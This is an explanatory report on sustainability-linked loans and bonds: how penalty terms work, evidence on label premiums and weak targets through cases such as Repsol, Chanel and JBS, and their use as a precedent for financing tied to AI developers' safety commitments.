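# Sustainability-linked loans and bonds as a precedent for AI safety-linked financing

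## What are sustainability-linked loans and bonds, and why compare them with AI safety terms?

Sustainability-linked loans and bonds are debts whose cost depends partly on whether the borrower meets a stated environmental or social target. A borrower that misses the target pays more interest, and under some contracts, mainly loans, one that meets it pays less. The borrower can spend the money on anything, whereas money from a green bond must go to specified kinds of project. Climate Bonds Initiative's *Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, a study by a non-profit that promotes climate investment, counted 279 billion dollars of sustainability-linked bonds by November 2023, from 469 issuers, including the governments of Chile and Uruguay. A lender could write a similar clause tied to an AI developer's safety performance, and sustainability-linked debt is the closest existing test of how that might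 work.

A company can borrow money from banks or by selling bonds to investors. The seller of a bond (the issuer) receives a sum now, usually pays a fixed rate of interest on it each year (the coupon), and repays the sum on a set date (the maturity). Large bank loans usually have a floating interest rate, made up of a benchmark rate that moves with the market and a margin that lenders charge for the risk of not being repaid. Bankers measure small differences in these rates in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point. An extra 25 basis points on a debt of 100 million euros costs the borrower 250,000 euros a year.

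### One bond from issue to maturity

Repsol, a Spanish oil and gas company, sold a sustainability-linked bond in the summer of 2021 whose test has now taken place. *Other Relevant Information* (2021), Repsol's notice at the time, describes a 650 million euro bond with a coupon of 0.375%, maturing in July 2029.

Every sustainability-linked bond needs a key performance indicator, a quantity to be measured. Repsol's is carbon intensity, in grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule of energy it supplies. The performance target was a 12% cut from the 2016 baseline of 77.7 grams, to 68.4 grams or less, by 2025. If Repsol missed the target, the coupon would rise by 25 basis points, and investors would receive the extra interest in the 2027, 2028 and 2029 payments.

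The observation date, when the target is tested, was the end of 2025. The result came out the following June, with an outside firm's limited assurance (a lighter check than a full audit). Repsol's *Carbon Intensity Indicator and Carbon Intensity Indicator Percentage for SLBs* reports 65.1 grams, a cut of 16.3%, which comfortably met the target. But in 2024 Repsol had changed how it counts businesses it only partly owns. Under the old method the cut was 11.0%, which narrowly missed the target. The company maintained that the new method was consistent with the contract, declined to say it had missed, and announced that it would pay anyway "in recognition of investor expectations". The coupon has been 0.625% since 6 July 2026.

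*The merits and mechanics of sustainability-linked bonds*, an investor's account of the case by Litvinskis, puts the extra interest at 1.625 million euros a year. Three payments total just under 4.9 million euros, or 0.75% of the sum borrowed. Repsol repays the 650 million euros in July 2029.

The first five of the bond's eight yearly coupons are paid at the original rate regardless of Repsol's carbon intensity, so investors receive no extra interest until six years after buying the bond. The target is also tested only once, in 2025. Repsol would still owe the higher coupon even if it halved its carbon intensity in 2027. Had it passed the test, it could have let its carbon intensity rise again without paying more on this bond.

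Repsol's terms are fairly ordinary. The Climate Bonds Initiative found coupon step-ups in 58% of sustainability-linked bonds, or 77% by value. The average step-up was 24.8 basis points per target. The next most common penalty is a redemption premium, a small extra amount the issuer pays on repayment. Bonds that only reward success, with a step-down and no step-up, are rare.

### A loan that reprices every year

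Bankers were already used to loan margins that vary. SBM Offshore's *Revolving Credit Facility (RCF)* describes a loan on which the company, a supplier to the offshore energy industry, pays a dollar benchmark rate plus a margin that ranges from 0.50% to 1.50% depending on how indebted it is. The margin also includes a sustainability adjustment. Sustainability-linked loans usually work this way, with the new clause, called a margin ratchet, added to a pricing formula that the lenders would have used anyway.

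Evoqua, an American water-treatment company, signed a loan of this type in April 2021, a revolving credit facility that lets it borrow up to 350 million dollars, repay and borrow again. The interest rate can move by five basis points in either direction, and the parties settle the adjustment once a year (Koplin, 2022, *Evoqua Activates ESG-Linked Adjustment Feature Under $350MM Revolving Credit Facility*).

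Suppose Evoqua has drawn the whole credit line, the benchmark rate is 4% and the margin is 1%. It pays 5%, or 17.5 million dollars a year. At the end of the year, it compares its indicators with that year's targets. Slaughter and May's *A Borrower's Guide to Sustainability-Linked Loan Terms* (2023) describes the standard arrangement, in which the borrower sends the lenders a certificate of the results with its annual report. An outside reviewer verifies the figures. If Evoqua has met its targets, the rate falls to 4.95% and it saves 175,000 dollars over the next year. If it has missed them, the rate rises to 5.05% and it pays 175,000 dollars more. Some contracts add a neutral band of results for which the margin does not change. The process repeats each year with that year's targets.

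Five basis points is at the top of the normal range for a borrower with a strong credit rating. Slaughter and May put that range at 2.5 to 5 basis points for all the indicators together. For riskier companies, whose margins are already higher, the range is typically 7.5 to 15.

Sustainability-linked loans have more frequent tests than the bonds and can reward borrowers as well as penalise them, but the rewards and penalties are smaller. Loans are also more private. A few banks know the borrower and can renegotiate with it, whereas a bond may have thousands of holders, which makes its terms hard to change. Borrowers don't have to publish their loan targets or results, and the Climate Bonds Initiative left loans out of its study because too little was disclosed. Most of the quantitative evidence on this market therefore comes from bonds, although the loans came first.

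### Where the market came from

The first known sustainability-linked loan was a credit facility of 1 billion euros that sixteen banks gave to the Dutch health technology company Philips in April 2017. ING (2017), the bank that designed it with Philips, explained that the interest rate would go down if the company's sustainability rating went up, and vice versa. The rating came from Sustainalytics, a firm that scores companies on their environmental and social conduct. Davies and Franklin (2017), lawyers in the field, wrote in *Sustainable Loans* that they knew of no earlier credit facility built this way.

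The first sustainability-linked loan was a credit line to Philips. It replaced a 1.8 billion euro line that the company had never drawn on, according to a footnote in the announcement (Philips, 2017). A borrower pays no interest on money it hasn't drawn, so a discount or surcharge on that interest changes nothing. If Philips also left the new line undrawn, the loan's sustainability terms had almost no financial effect.

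The first sustainability-linked bond is usually considered to be the one that Enel, the Italian electricity company, sold in September 2019, though the Climate Bonds Initiative dates the first to December 2018 and credits a Beijing infrastructure company. Enel's bond raised 1.5 billion dollars. According to Latham & Watkins, the banks' law firm, the target was for renewables to make up at least 55% of the group's generating capacity by the end of 2021. The share was already 45.9% in June 2019. Missing the target would have added 25 basis points to the 2.65% coupon. Enel announced in a press release, available as Next Finance's *Enel launches the world's first "general purpose SDG linked bond*, that the label had saved it 20 basis points compared with an ordinary bond. A month later, Enel signed a bank credit line with the same 55% target. Its adjustment also applied to the fee on undrawn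 money, which fixes the weakness in the Philips design.

The loan market's trade associations then published rules in 2019, and the International Capital Market Association (ICMA), which represents the bond market, followed in 2020. The current versions are the *Sustainability-Linked Loan Principles* (2025) from the Loan Market Association (LMA) and the *Sustainability-Linked Bond Principles* (2024) from ICMA. Both have the same five core components.

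| Component | Bonds | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of indicator | Central to the issuer's business, measurable by a consistent method, open to outside checking and benchmarking | Much the same, but outside checking only "where feasible" |
| Setting of target | Beyond business as usual; fixed by the time of issue | Also beyond what regulation requires; normally a new target for each year |
| Effect on the debt | Usually a change of coupon, which should be "meaningful" beside the original terms | Usually a lower margin for success and a higher one for failure |
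| Reporting | Published at least once a year | To the lenders at least once a year; publication encouraged |
| Verification | Outside check of results required | Outside check of results required |

Both texts are entirely voluntary, and they only recommend getting an outside opinion on the quality of the indicators and targets before signing. Under ICMA's disclaimer, the principles give nobody any rights, and the banks selling a bond are not responsible if the issuer breaks its commitments. Slaughter and May find that the market still follows the loan principles quite closely, because they determine in practice whether a loan may carry the label. The associations keep adding detail. The LMA's *Sustainable Lending* page lists new guidance on the loan principles from November 2026, and ICMA maintains a spreadsheet of model indicators.

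Once a bond's terms include a target and an interest-rate step-up, the issuer is contractually required to pay the extra interest if it misses the target, whether or not the guidelines that inspired those terms are binding.

### Why AI developers come into it

Larger AI developers also make commitments, in published safety frameworks that state which dangers they test their models for and what they will do if they find them. These commitments are mostly voluntary, and a developer can usually revise its own framework. Breaking a commitment may damage the developer's reputation, but it seldom costs the developer an amount of money that could be known in advance. A price term in a loan or bond would set that amount when the deal is signed.

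Companies with climate targets were in much the same position. Slaughter and May point out that such targets exist independently of any loan. Repsol's bond added a fixed starting point, a date, an outside check and a price for missing the target. When Repsol changed how it counted, investors with money at stake could compare the new figure with a written target. An AI developer's lenders have no such target to refer to when it rewrites a safety threshold.

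The format has practical advantages. Borrowers may spend the money on anything, so lenders would not have to work out whether it went to safety research or to chips. The format also developed without legislation, going from one Dutch loan to a set of market rules in two years.

The analogy is weakest for the indicator. People can dispute a figure in grams per megajoule, as Repsol's case shows, but past measurements of it exist, and other energy companies report similar figures. ICMA asks for at least three years of past measurements where feasible, and for comparison with peers or with science. It is hard to see what past measurements or comparisons an AI developer would offer for most of the dangers its framework covers.

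There is no publicly known loan or bond whose price depends on an AI developer's safety performance. At least one of the AI industry's suppliers has sustainability-linked terms, since the chipmaker AMD has a credit agreement with a section headed "Sustainability Adjustments". Any judgement about safety-linked debt has to be inferred from the record of debt linked to carbon targets, and people who know that record well disagree about it.

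Sceptics say the borrower gets good publicity and perhaps a lower rate, while risking only a small penalty if it misses a target that it expected to meet. In a review that Slaughter and May cite, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority called the margin adjustments on loans "de minimis". The Climate Bonds Initiative, which wants the market to grow, judged the criticism of the bonds "largely valid" and found that only 14% of the bonds met its own standard for climate targets. But it blamed poor design and weak company plans, and defended the idea of linking interest to results.

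Defenders see these instruments as young and beginning to work. Litvinskis takes the Repsol step-up as confirmation that the penalties can be enforceable, but that goes too far, because Repsol paid voluntarily and never conceded that it had to. The case does support the narrower claim that a large company preferred paying to arguing with its bondholders. In S&P Global's *Higher costs loom for sustainability-linked bond issuers as deadlines approach* (2023), Nicholas Pfaff, ICMA's head of sustainable finance, asked for patience. He argued that green bonds took about ten years to mature and that sustainability-linked bonds need a decade before anyone can say how well they have worked. ICMA writes the bond principles, so Pfaff is hardly neutral, but his point about timing is sound. Most of the bonds from the boom of 2020 and 2021 are only now reaching their test dates, after a slowdown in new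 issues.

Defenders can cite a missed target as proof that the target was hard and the penalty real, while sceptics can cite it as proof that the penalty was too small to change anything. So a missed target alone doesn't settle their disagreement, which is about whether borrowers act differently because of the clause. A penalty can only change a borrower's behaviour if it is large enough to notice, attached to a target the borrower might really miss, and hard to escape.

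## How large is the penalty compared with what the borrower gains?

Of 427 bonds with a coupon step-up, 52% had a step-up of exactly 25 basis points, 28% had a smaller one and 18% a larger one (Feldhütter, Halskov and Krebbers, 2024, *Pricing of sustainability-linked bonds*). The 25-basis-point figure looks more like a convention than an amount calculated for each borrower. Poggensee (2025) points out in *Essays on Sustainable Finance* that companies choose it regardless of their credit rating or coupon, although it is a large increase for a company that borrows at 0.5% and a very small one for a company that borrows at 8%.

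The cost of a miss also depends on how long the higher rate lasts. *Who pays for sustainability?* (Kölbel and Lambillon, 2022) gives the example of Holcim, a European cement company that sold an 850 million euro bond in 2020 with a coupon of 0.5% and a step-up of 75 basis points. A miss would more than double the interest rate, but only for about a year, because the target is for 2030 and the bond matures in 2031. The extra interest would be some 6.4 million euros, the same as for a 25 basis point step-up that lasted three years.

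These are small sums for large companies. General Mills, the American food company, has a 500 million dollar bond with a 25 basis point step-up and had a 1 billion dollar loan with a maximum penalty of 10 basis points. If it missed both targets it would pay 2.25 million dollars a year. Feldhütter and colleagues compared this with the 430.9 million dollars of interest that General Mills paid in 2021, and got an increase of 0.52%. They judged that too small to affect the company in a material way. (Enel's missed target in 2024, which raised the coupon on ten bonds at once, added 0.44% to its interest bill.)

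### The borrower's sum

In return for the risk of a penalty, a company may get to borrow more cheaply, because some investors accept a lower interest rate on a bond with a sustainability label. Call this label premium g, in basis points a year. The company saves it in each of the T years of the bond's life. If it misses the target, it pays a step-up of s from year t until the bond matures, which is T − t years. With a probability p of missing, the expected net gain before discounting is

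gT − ps(T − t)

If a company issues a seven-year, 500 million euro bond with a label premium of 9 basis points, it saves 450,000 euros a year, or 3.15 million over the life of the bond. If it misses its target, a step-up of 25 basis points that applies only in the last two years would cost it 1.25 million a year, or 2.5 million in total. A company that was certain to miss would therefore still come out 650,000 euros ahead. With a one in four chance of missing, its expected gain would be about 2.5 million. Discounting increases the gain from a certain miss, since the savings start at once and the penalty comes at the end. At a discount rate of 4%, that gain is worth about 760,000 euros in today's money.

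The break-even premium on this bond is 7.1 basis points. At any higher premium, the company makes money even if it never tries to meet the target.

The company keeps the premium whether or not it meets the target, because investors set the price on the day of the sale and can't take the saving back later. After the sale, only the 2.5 million euro penalty is at stake. If meeting the target would cost 20 million, a company that cared only about this bond would pay the penalty instead, whether the premium had been 2 basis points or 20. A generous premium does harm before the sale, by making the bond attractive to companies that don't intend to meet the target.

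### Is there a "free lunch"?

To measure the premium, one has to know what the same company would have paid on an ordinary bond. Kölbel and Lambillon looked for a real one. They matched each sustainability-linked bond with an ordinary bond from the same issuer, in the same currency, with the same type of coupon and the same rank in the queue for repayment. Among the candidates they picked the closest in issue date, maturity and size, allowing a gap of up to five years between the issue dates. Then they compared the two yields at issue. (The yield is the annual return to an investor who holds the bond until it matures.)

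Kölbel and Lambillon's January 2022 draft compared 102 pairs of bonds. On average, the sustainability-linked bond yielded 29.2 basis points less than the other bond in its pair, which was more than the average step-up of 26.6 basis points. The average issuer would therefore have gained even if the step-up had applied from the first day, and Kölbel and Lambillon called this a "free lunch". However, about a third of the companies saved nothing.

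By December 2022 Kölbel and Lambillon had 145 pairs, and the average premium had fallen to 9.1 basis points, which was no longer statistically significant. That average combines two very different periods, since bonds from 2021 yielded 34 basis points less than their matches and bonds from the first half of 2022 yielded 42 more. Companies had sold most of the matching bonds before interest rates rose in 2022, and the 2022 gap disappeared once Kölbel and Lambillon adjusted for interest rates and credit conditions. The same adjustment raised the overall premium to between 19 and 22 basis points, nearly all of it from 2021. The 9 basis points in the worked example is therefore a convenient middle figure, and few issuers will have received a premium close to it.

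The December version still found a free lunch for the average issuer, which saved 7.1 million dollars over the life of the bond and risked a penalty of at most 4.1 million. But only 64 of the 145 bonds, fewer than half, saved their issuer more than the maximum penalty. Measured in basis points, the penalty is larger than the saving on average terms. A premium of 9.1 basis points over the average life of 7.1 years comes to 65 basis points, while the average step-up of 25.7 over an average of 3.0 years comes to 77. The dollar result must therefore come from big savings on some large or long bonds.

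Feldhütter and colleagues disagree even with that. For each day a sustainability-linked bond traded, they built an artificial comparison bond from two ordinary bonds of the same company, usually one that matured earlier and one later. For a bond with six years left, for example, they could take ordinary bonds with five and eight years left and average their spreads (yield minus the benchmark rate), giving the five-year bond two-thirds of the weight. Their sample covers 75 bonds from April 2020 to March 2024.

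Feldhütter and colleagues also separated two reasons an investor might accept a lower yield, a liking for the label and the chance of receiving the step-up. On 24 of the bonds, a company that misses its target must give money to charity or buy carbon offsets instead of paying investors more. Any saving on these bonds must therefore come from the label, and it averaged 1.9 basis points. They then used company characteristics to estimate a label premium of 1.2 basis points for the bonds with payments to investors. This step is somewhat uncertain because the biggest issuers of charity-type bonds are mostly Japanese and differ from the rest in size and credit rating. The estimate also changed between drafts, as Kölbel and Lambillon's did. A draft from a year earlier, *Pricing of Sustainability Linked Bonds* (Feldhütter, Halskov and Krebbers, 2023), put the premium at 4 to 7 basis points.

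The estimated chance of a miss is based on the history of each company's indicator. If the indicator keeps changing at its past rate and with its past variability, the average probability of missing the target is 39%. If the company doubles that rate after selling the bond, the probability falls to 14%. Many companies had published only a few years of data, so the individual estimates are rough.

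Finally, Feldhütter and colleagues tested for mispricing. An investor should pay extra for a bond that might pay a step-up, but never more than the sum of all the possible step-ups. For each 100 dollars of face value, investors paid 58 cents more for a sustainability-linked bond than for its artificial twin, and the possible step-ups added up to 1.04 dollars. This premium was within the limits, and they concluded that there was no evidence of mispricing.

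This is an easy test to pass, though. Of the 58 cents, investors paid about 6 for the label and 52 for the chance of a step-up, which was worth only about 10 to 30 cents on the study's own probabilities. Feldhütter and colleagues interpret the difference as the price of insurance, because the step-up pays out when a company's environmental or social record is disappointing. Even so, the company receives more for the promise than it will probably have to pay. Sustainability-linked bonds also tend to be newer than ordinary ones and trade more often, and the 58 cents shrank to almost nothing when the researchers adjusted for this.

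### Why the estimates differ

Most of the disagreement seems to come from the dates of the comparison bonds. In Kölbel and Lambillon's pairs, the ordinary bond was issued an average of 528 days before the sustainability-linked one. The average issue date was March 2020 for the ordinary bonds, when Covid hit the markets, and September 2021 for the sustainability-linked bonds, when markets were much calmer. Feldhütter and colleagues argue that this difference in timing alone could produce a "free lunch". Kölbel and Lambillon call the time lag the Achilles heel of their method. Their corrections for it made the premium larger, which counts against the critics' explanation, but corrections based on market-wide rates can't fully remove changes in how investors saw each company.

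The two studies also measure bonds at different times. A borrower's savings depend on the yield at issue, which Kölbel and Lambillon studied, whereas Feldhütter and colleagues used prices from later trading between investors. In principle, a company could get a good price at issue that later trading didn't reflect.

Poggensee's results make this unlikely to be the main explanation. For each of 45 issuers, Poggensee fitted a curve to the yields of the company's ordinary bonds on the day it priced its sustainability-linked bond, and used it to estimate what an ordinary bond of the same maturity would have yielded. This measures the yield at issue without the time lag. The average premium was 4.7 basis points at issue and 3 in later trading. That difference of less than 2 basis points is far too small to explain the 20 or so that Kölbel and Lambillon found after their corrections. Poggensee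 also found that results varied widely between companies, from a saving of 34 basis points to an extra cost of 16, and that the premium had disappeared by the second half of 2022. The method only works for companies with several ordinary bonds outstanding, so it provides little evidence about smaller or first-time borrowers.

Kocyigit, Schiereck and Hachenberg, in *The Sustainium Effect and Step-up Penalties of Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, returned to matching pairs of real bonds, with issue dates up to four years apart. They found a premium of 13 to 30 basis points for 90 bonds from 2021 to 2023. The earlier estimates they review range from at most 5 basis points to more than 50.

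The table applies the main estimates to the 500 million euro bond from the worked example, where the maximum penalty is 2.5 million.

| Estimate | Premium, basis points | Saved over seven years | Result if the company misses the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kölbel and Lambillon, January 2022 | 29.2 | €10.2 million | €7.7 million gain |
| Kölbel and Lambillon, December 2022 | 9.1 | €3.2 million | €0.7 million gain |
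| Kocyigit and colleagues | 13.3 to 30.2 | €4.7 to 10.6 million | €2.2 to 8.1 million gain |
| Poggensee, at issue | 4.7 | €1.6 million | €0.9 million loss |
| Feldhütter and colleagues, label only | 1 to 2 | €0.4 to 0.7 million | €1.8 to 2.2 million loss |

The same-day comparisons deserve more weight, and they put the premium below the break-even of 7.1 basis points. A company that sells a sustainability-linked bond with no intention of meeting the target will therefore probably lose a little money. Some companies did save more than the penalty could cost them in 2021, when demand for the label was at its height, but that advantage doesn't look permanent. *Financial Incentives for US Corporate Green Bonds* (Kim, 2025) found a similar decline in American green bonds, where an average premium of 21 basis points shrank and had become an extra cost by 2023, though it also found that sustainability-linked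 bonds gave their issuers larger benefits than green bonds.

The studies' estimates differ much less for a company with an ordinary chance of success. The expected penalty on the example bond is just under 1 million euros with a 39% chance of missing the target, and 350,000 euros with a 14% chance. Poggensee's premium covers either penalty. The label premium in Feldhütter and colleagues covers the smaller one but not the larger, not counting anything investors pay for the chance of a step-up. For most issuers, then, the expected net cost of the clause is near zero.

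### Do investors pay for a bigger penalty?

In most of these studies, investors don't seem to value larger penalties. If they did, a company confident of meeting its target could offer a step-up of 100 basis points and borrow more cheaply. Neither Kölbel and Lambillon nor Kocyigit and colleagues found a significant link between the step-up and the premium. In Poggensee's sample, bonds with larger step-ups relative to their coupons had, if anything, slightly higher yields. Companies with very high sustainability scores borrowed 8 to 10 basis points more cheaply than others, which suggests that investors were looking at the company rather than the step-up.

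The exception is Feldhütter and colleagues, who found that an extra dollar of possible penalty went with roughly an extra dollar on the price of the bond. That is too much to take literally, since it would make sense only if the borrower were certain to miss its target. But it suggests that investors who trade these bonds notice the size of the penalty, even if buyers at issue mostly look at the label.

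Lefournier (2023), an associate expert at a French research chair on energy, thinks choosing better numbers can't fix the problem. In this account, a sustainability-linked bond and an ordinary bond from the same company should and do have the same yield. No combination of step-up, timing and probability lowers the company's borrowing costs by much, and a large step-up is in neither the issuer's nor the investors' interest. That would explain why step-ups have stayed so close to 25 basis points. It also means that competition between borrowers is unlikely to push penalties up.

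### Loans

Margin ratchets are even smaller. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Responsible Capital*, the law firm's review of its loan data, describes the adjustments as typically "a few basis points", consistent with the ranges Slaughter and May give. Adjustments tend to be wider where the margin can rise or fall than where it can only fall.

If the margin falls by m when the borrower passes and rises by m when it fails, and the chance of failing is p, the borrower's expected gain each year is m(1 − 2p). This is positive whenever the borrower is more likely to pass than to fail. On a fully drawn loan of 500 million euros with a five basis point ratchet, the borrower gains or loses 250,000 euros a year. With a one in four chance of failing, its expected gain is 125,000 euros a year, from which it must pay for the outside check.

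That assumes the bank starts from the same margin as on an ordinary loan, which may not be true. Dong and Lu's *Why Banks Issue Sustainability-Linked Loans* studied 1,103 deals from 2017 to 2022 and found that banks charged higher margins on sustainability-linked loans than on others. A starting margin five basis points higher would cancel the whole reward in the example. An early draft of a study by Du, Harford and Shin (2023) found no reduction in what borrowers paid.

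The same draft suggested that banks were the ones that benefited, because they attracted more deposits after making these loans. The current version, *Who Benefits from Sustainability-linked Loans?* (Du, Harford and Shin, 2026), covers loans up to 2024 and reports that the average effect on deposits was a loss. Banks that made such loans early gained deposits, but banks that made them later lost deposits as suspicions of greenwashing grew. The borrowers default less often than similar companies, which is good for the banks, but this is mostly because they were already safer before they signed. That finding also differs from the 2023 draft, which found no evidence that banks favoured low-risk borrowers. If the current version is right, the banks' main benefit is a sustainability label on loans to customers they would have been willing to lend to anyway.

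### Is reputation the real penalty?

Defenders of these instruments often accept that the step-up is small but say the main deterrent is damage to the company's reputation. A company that misses a published target, with a date and an outside check, is embarrassed in front of the people it borrows from and may have to pay more the next time. This is plausible. Suppose the company in the worked example has 5 billion euros of debt in total. If a miss raised the cost of all that debt by one basis point for five years, the company would lose 2.5 million euros, as much as the entire step-up. A rise of ten basis points would cost it 25 million euros.

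There is some evidence that investors treat the bonds as a sign of commitment. Kölbel and Lambillon found that a company's first sustainability-linked bond earned a premium about 30 basis points larger than its later ones. They argue that a target in a contract is more credible than a pledge because it carries a penalty and invites scrutiny. Poggensee found that share prices rise when companies announce these bonds, and that the size of the penalty doesn't explain the rise. A company that benefits from looking committed could lose that benefit if it misses its target.

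However, the argument depends on companies being punished for breaking the promise, and there is much less evidence of that than of a reward for making it. *Binding Commitments and Credit Spreads in Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Long, Mohaddes and Ul Haq, 2026) examined 915 bonds and found only limited and mixed price reactions when companies disclosed their results or failed to disclose them. It did find signs that companies borrow more cheaply when the contract is easier to enforce, by 4 to 10 basis points for a typical difference between contracts, but the result weakened under stricter matching and the paper doesn't claim that the terms caused the saving. The first-bond premium also weakens the argument, because if later bonds earn little extra, a company that has already sold its first has little premium left to lose. The penalty would have to come through higher costs on its ordinary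 borrowing, which none of these studies measures.

Missing a target can damage a borrower's reputation only if people find out. Bond issuers publish their targets and results, but GlobalCapital's *How sustainability-linked loans went wrong* reports that nearly all loan borrowers keep the details private, often because their official targets are for 2025 or 2030 and they don't want to reveal annual ones. A borrower that misses a private target may lose some goodwill with its banks, but otherwise its only penalty is the few basis points in the contract.

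## How demanding are the targets?

A penalty of any size has no effect if the borrower was going to meet the target anyway. Targets on sustainability-linked debt can be weak in four main ways. Some borrowers have already met the target, or nearly met it, when they sign. Some promise only what their existing trend would deliver. Some tie the target to an outside firm's rating, which they don't control. Others set a target that covers only a small part of the harm they cause.

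### From Chanel to Traton

The fashion company Chanel sold 600 million euros of sustainability-linked bonds in September 2020. One of its targets was to cut supply-chain emissions by 10% between 2018 and 2030. When the bonds were sold, those emissions were already 21% below the 2018 level, according to Bloomberg's *Empty ESG Pledges Ensure Bonds Benefit Companies, Not the Planet*. Chanel could have let them rise by about 14% over the next ten years and still met the target.

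In Chanel's defence, the target allowed for sales growth. BNP Paribas, which arranged the sale, described the 10% cut as equivalent to a 40% cut per unit sold. Both figures can be right only if Chanel expected to sell about 50% more units by 2030, and that growth could have pushed emissions back up. Even so, investors bought bonds whose target required no improvement on what Chanel had already achieved.

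Enbridge, a Canadian pipeline company, sold 2.3 billion dollars of bonds in 2023 with a target of cutting its emissions intensity by 35% between 2018 and 2030. It had already achieved a 27% cut by the end of 2021, as Investment Magazine's *SLBs and the often tenuous link to sustainability* (2025) points out. That left eight percentage points to cut over nine years, after an average of nine points a year over the previous three. Under ICMA's principles, targets should go beyond business as usual, but the issuer knows far more than anyone else about what business as usual would be.

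Intensity can also fall when a company does nothing to cut its emissions. At Suzano, a Brazilian pulp and paper company, it fell in 2020 because strong demand raised production, according to Capital Monitor.

Traton, a truck maker, sold a bond whose indicator depends on its ESG score, an outside rating of its environmental, social and governance record. The 2017 Philips loan used a rating in the same way. An agency can change its method, or mark a company down because competitors improved faster, so the score may fall when the company improves or rise when it does nothing. The result therefore depends partly on luck, which is a separate problem from the target being too easy. The Climate Bonds Initiative advises issuers not to use ratings.

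The most common fault in climate targets is that they leave out most of a company's emissions. Companies divide their emissions into scope 1 (what they emit themselves), scope 2 (what power stations emit to supply their electricity) and scope 3 (everything else, including emissions from suppliers and customers). Enbridge's target covers only scopes 1 and 2, although most of the emissions come from customers burning the fuel it delivers. Seven of the ten largest issuers in the Climate Bonds Initiative's study left scope 3 out of the targets in all or most of their bonds, even though it was the largest source of emissions in their industries.

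### The JBS bonds

JBS, a Brazilian company and the world's largest meat processor, sold about $3.2 billion of sustainability-linked bonds in 2021. It promised to cut its emissions per tonne of product by 30%, from 0.269 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2019 to 0.188 in 2030. The target covers only JBS's own operations and the electricity they use, which by the company's own estimate accounted for less than 10% of its emissions. It excludes methane from cattle on suppliers' farms and emissions from clearing forest for those cattle.

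Investors could have read this before they bought. ISS ESG's *Second Party Opinion* (2021), a review that JBS commissioned, called the target ambitious compared with the company's past and with its industry. But it found no evidence that the target matched the Paris climate goals, and it called the indicator "not material to the whole corporate value chain". It still judged the bonds to be in line with ICMA's principles. (The same document ranked JBS 118th of 256 food and drink companies for sustainability, which puts it in the better half and shows how much an overall rating can hide.)

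The warning had little effect on demand. Investors placed nearly $4.8 billion of orders for the first $1 billion bond, according to an open letter by campaigners, BankTrack's *Concerns on the issuance of US$ 1 billion in sustainability-linked bond* (2021). JBS completed the sale within a day, and GlobalCapital's *JBS shows SLB label is nothing without scrutiny* suggests that many fund managers would not have had time to notice the opinion's criticism. Some bankers involved in such sales acknowledged that certain large investors were trying to buy anything with an ESG label.

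JBS said its industry had no widely accepted way to measure scope 3 emissions, so it had started with the emissions it controlled. That is a reasonable argument for keeping scope 3 out of a contract, since it would be unfair to base a penalty on a number that nobody can measure. But JBS also promoted the bonds with a pledge to reach net-zero emissions across its whole supply chain by 2040, and no payment depended on that pledge.

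In January 2023 an environmental group complained about this to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator. The complaint, which Mighty Earth (2024) later published, accuses JBS of misleading investors about its path to net zero. It cites outside estimates that the company's emissions grew by between 17% and 56% from 2016 to 2021, reaching 288 million tonnes a year. The range is wide because JBS had stopped disclosing how many animals it slaughters. JBS would pay a penalty only for missing the 30% target, not for falling short of its climate commitments in general, as the complaint wrongly suggests. JBS could meet that target while its total emissions grew.

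The SEC has announced no finding. It investigates such tips privately, as the law firm Katten explains in *Whistleblower complaint capitalizes on SEC interest in sustainability fraud*, so outsiders can't tell how far it looked into this one. In 2025 it cleared JBS to list its shares in New York despite the complaint.

Cases elsewhere have produced little more. New York's attorney general sued JBS in 2024 over the net-zero pledge. A court dismissed the case in January 2025 but let the state try again, and it counted the 1 billion dollar bond among the steps JBS had taken towards its goal, according to *JBS settles NY AG greenwashing suit for $1.1 million* (2025). The bond had helped JBS defend a pledge covering all its emissions, even though it left out more than nine-tenths of them. JBS later settled for 1.1 million dollars and agreed to change its environmental marketing. Mighty Earth also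 complained to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) in October 2025 about Barclays, which underwrote the bonds, and sued JBS in Washington, DC. That lawsuit was still pending in June 2026, according to Arnold & Porter (2026).

In July 2026 JBS dropped its net-zero goal and its plans to cut scope 3 emissions, but kept the 30% target (ESG Today's *World’s Largest Beef Producer JBS Drops Supply Chain Net Zero Goal*). Scope 3 makes up about 97% of the company's emissions. Only the 30% target, which covers scope 1 and 2 intensity, could cost JBS money. Just Food reports that this intensity had fallen 18.8% by 2025. A straight line from 2019 to the 2030 target would have required 16.4%, so JBS was ahead of schedule.

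### How many bonds have weak targets?

The Climate Bonds Initiative's 2024 study put 768 bonds, issued between December 2018 and November 2023, through a series of tests and rejected each bond at the first one it failed:

1. The bond has a target for greenhouse gas emissions.
2. The target doesn't count carbon offsets, and doesn't measure emissions against money, such as revenue.
3. It covers the main sources of emissions in the company's industry.
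4. It is steep enough for that industry's share of keeping global warming well below 2°C, the goal of the Paris Agreement.

A bond could pass the fourth test if its target would reach the required level by 2030, or if the target matched the required percentage cut and the company had a good enough plan. In the end, 105 bonds (14%) passed, accounting for 17% of the money raised.

| Result | Bonds | Billions of dollars |
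|---|---|---|
| Passed | 105 | 47.2 |
| No greenhouse gas target | 320 | 73.3 |
| Important emissions left out | 200 | 110.5 |
| Target not public | 84 | 20.9 |
| Wholly or partly too shallow | 39 | 18.0 |
| Emissions measured against money | 20 | 9.5 |

Some of the other 86% may have had demanding targets. The largest group failed because it had no emissions target, but it includes bonds with targets for access to medicine and bonds like Enel's first, which had a target for renewable capacity. Of the 364 bonds with a public emissions target, 29% passed. The "too shallow" row, with 39 bonds, undercounts shallow targets because many bonds that had them had already failed an earlier test.

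The study also used a lenient test for governments, comparing them only with their own national climate pledges. All six of Chile's bonds passed, and they account for almost a fifth of the money in the top row. But another assessment, cited in the study, ranked Chile's 2030 target the second least ambitious among 13 high-income countries.

Bloomberg's journalists examined more than 100 bonds sold in Europe, worth almost 70 billion euros, and similarly found that most had climate targets that were weak, irrelevant or already achieved (BusinessTech's *Greenwashing derailing climate goals*, a reprint of the investigation).

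The Climate Bonds Initiative also checked the progress of the 50 largest corporate issuers in late 2023. Every bond whose issuer had already met the targets had failed the alignment test. Bonds that had passed the test were more likely to be behind schedule. Companies with the most credible climate targets were therefore more exposed to the penalty than companies with weaker targets.

### Why do easy targets persist?

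In theory, a company that sets a harder target should pay a lower coupon, because investors are more likely to receive the step-up. The Anthropocene Fixed Income Institute, a non-profit that studies bonds and climate, makes this argument in its *NZAOA sustainability-linked bond workshop* (2023).

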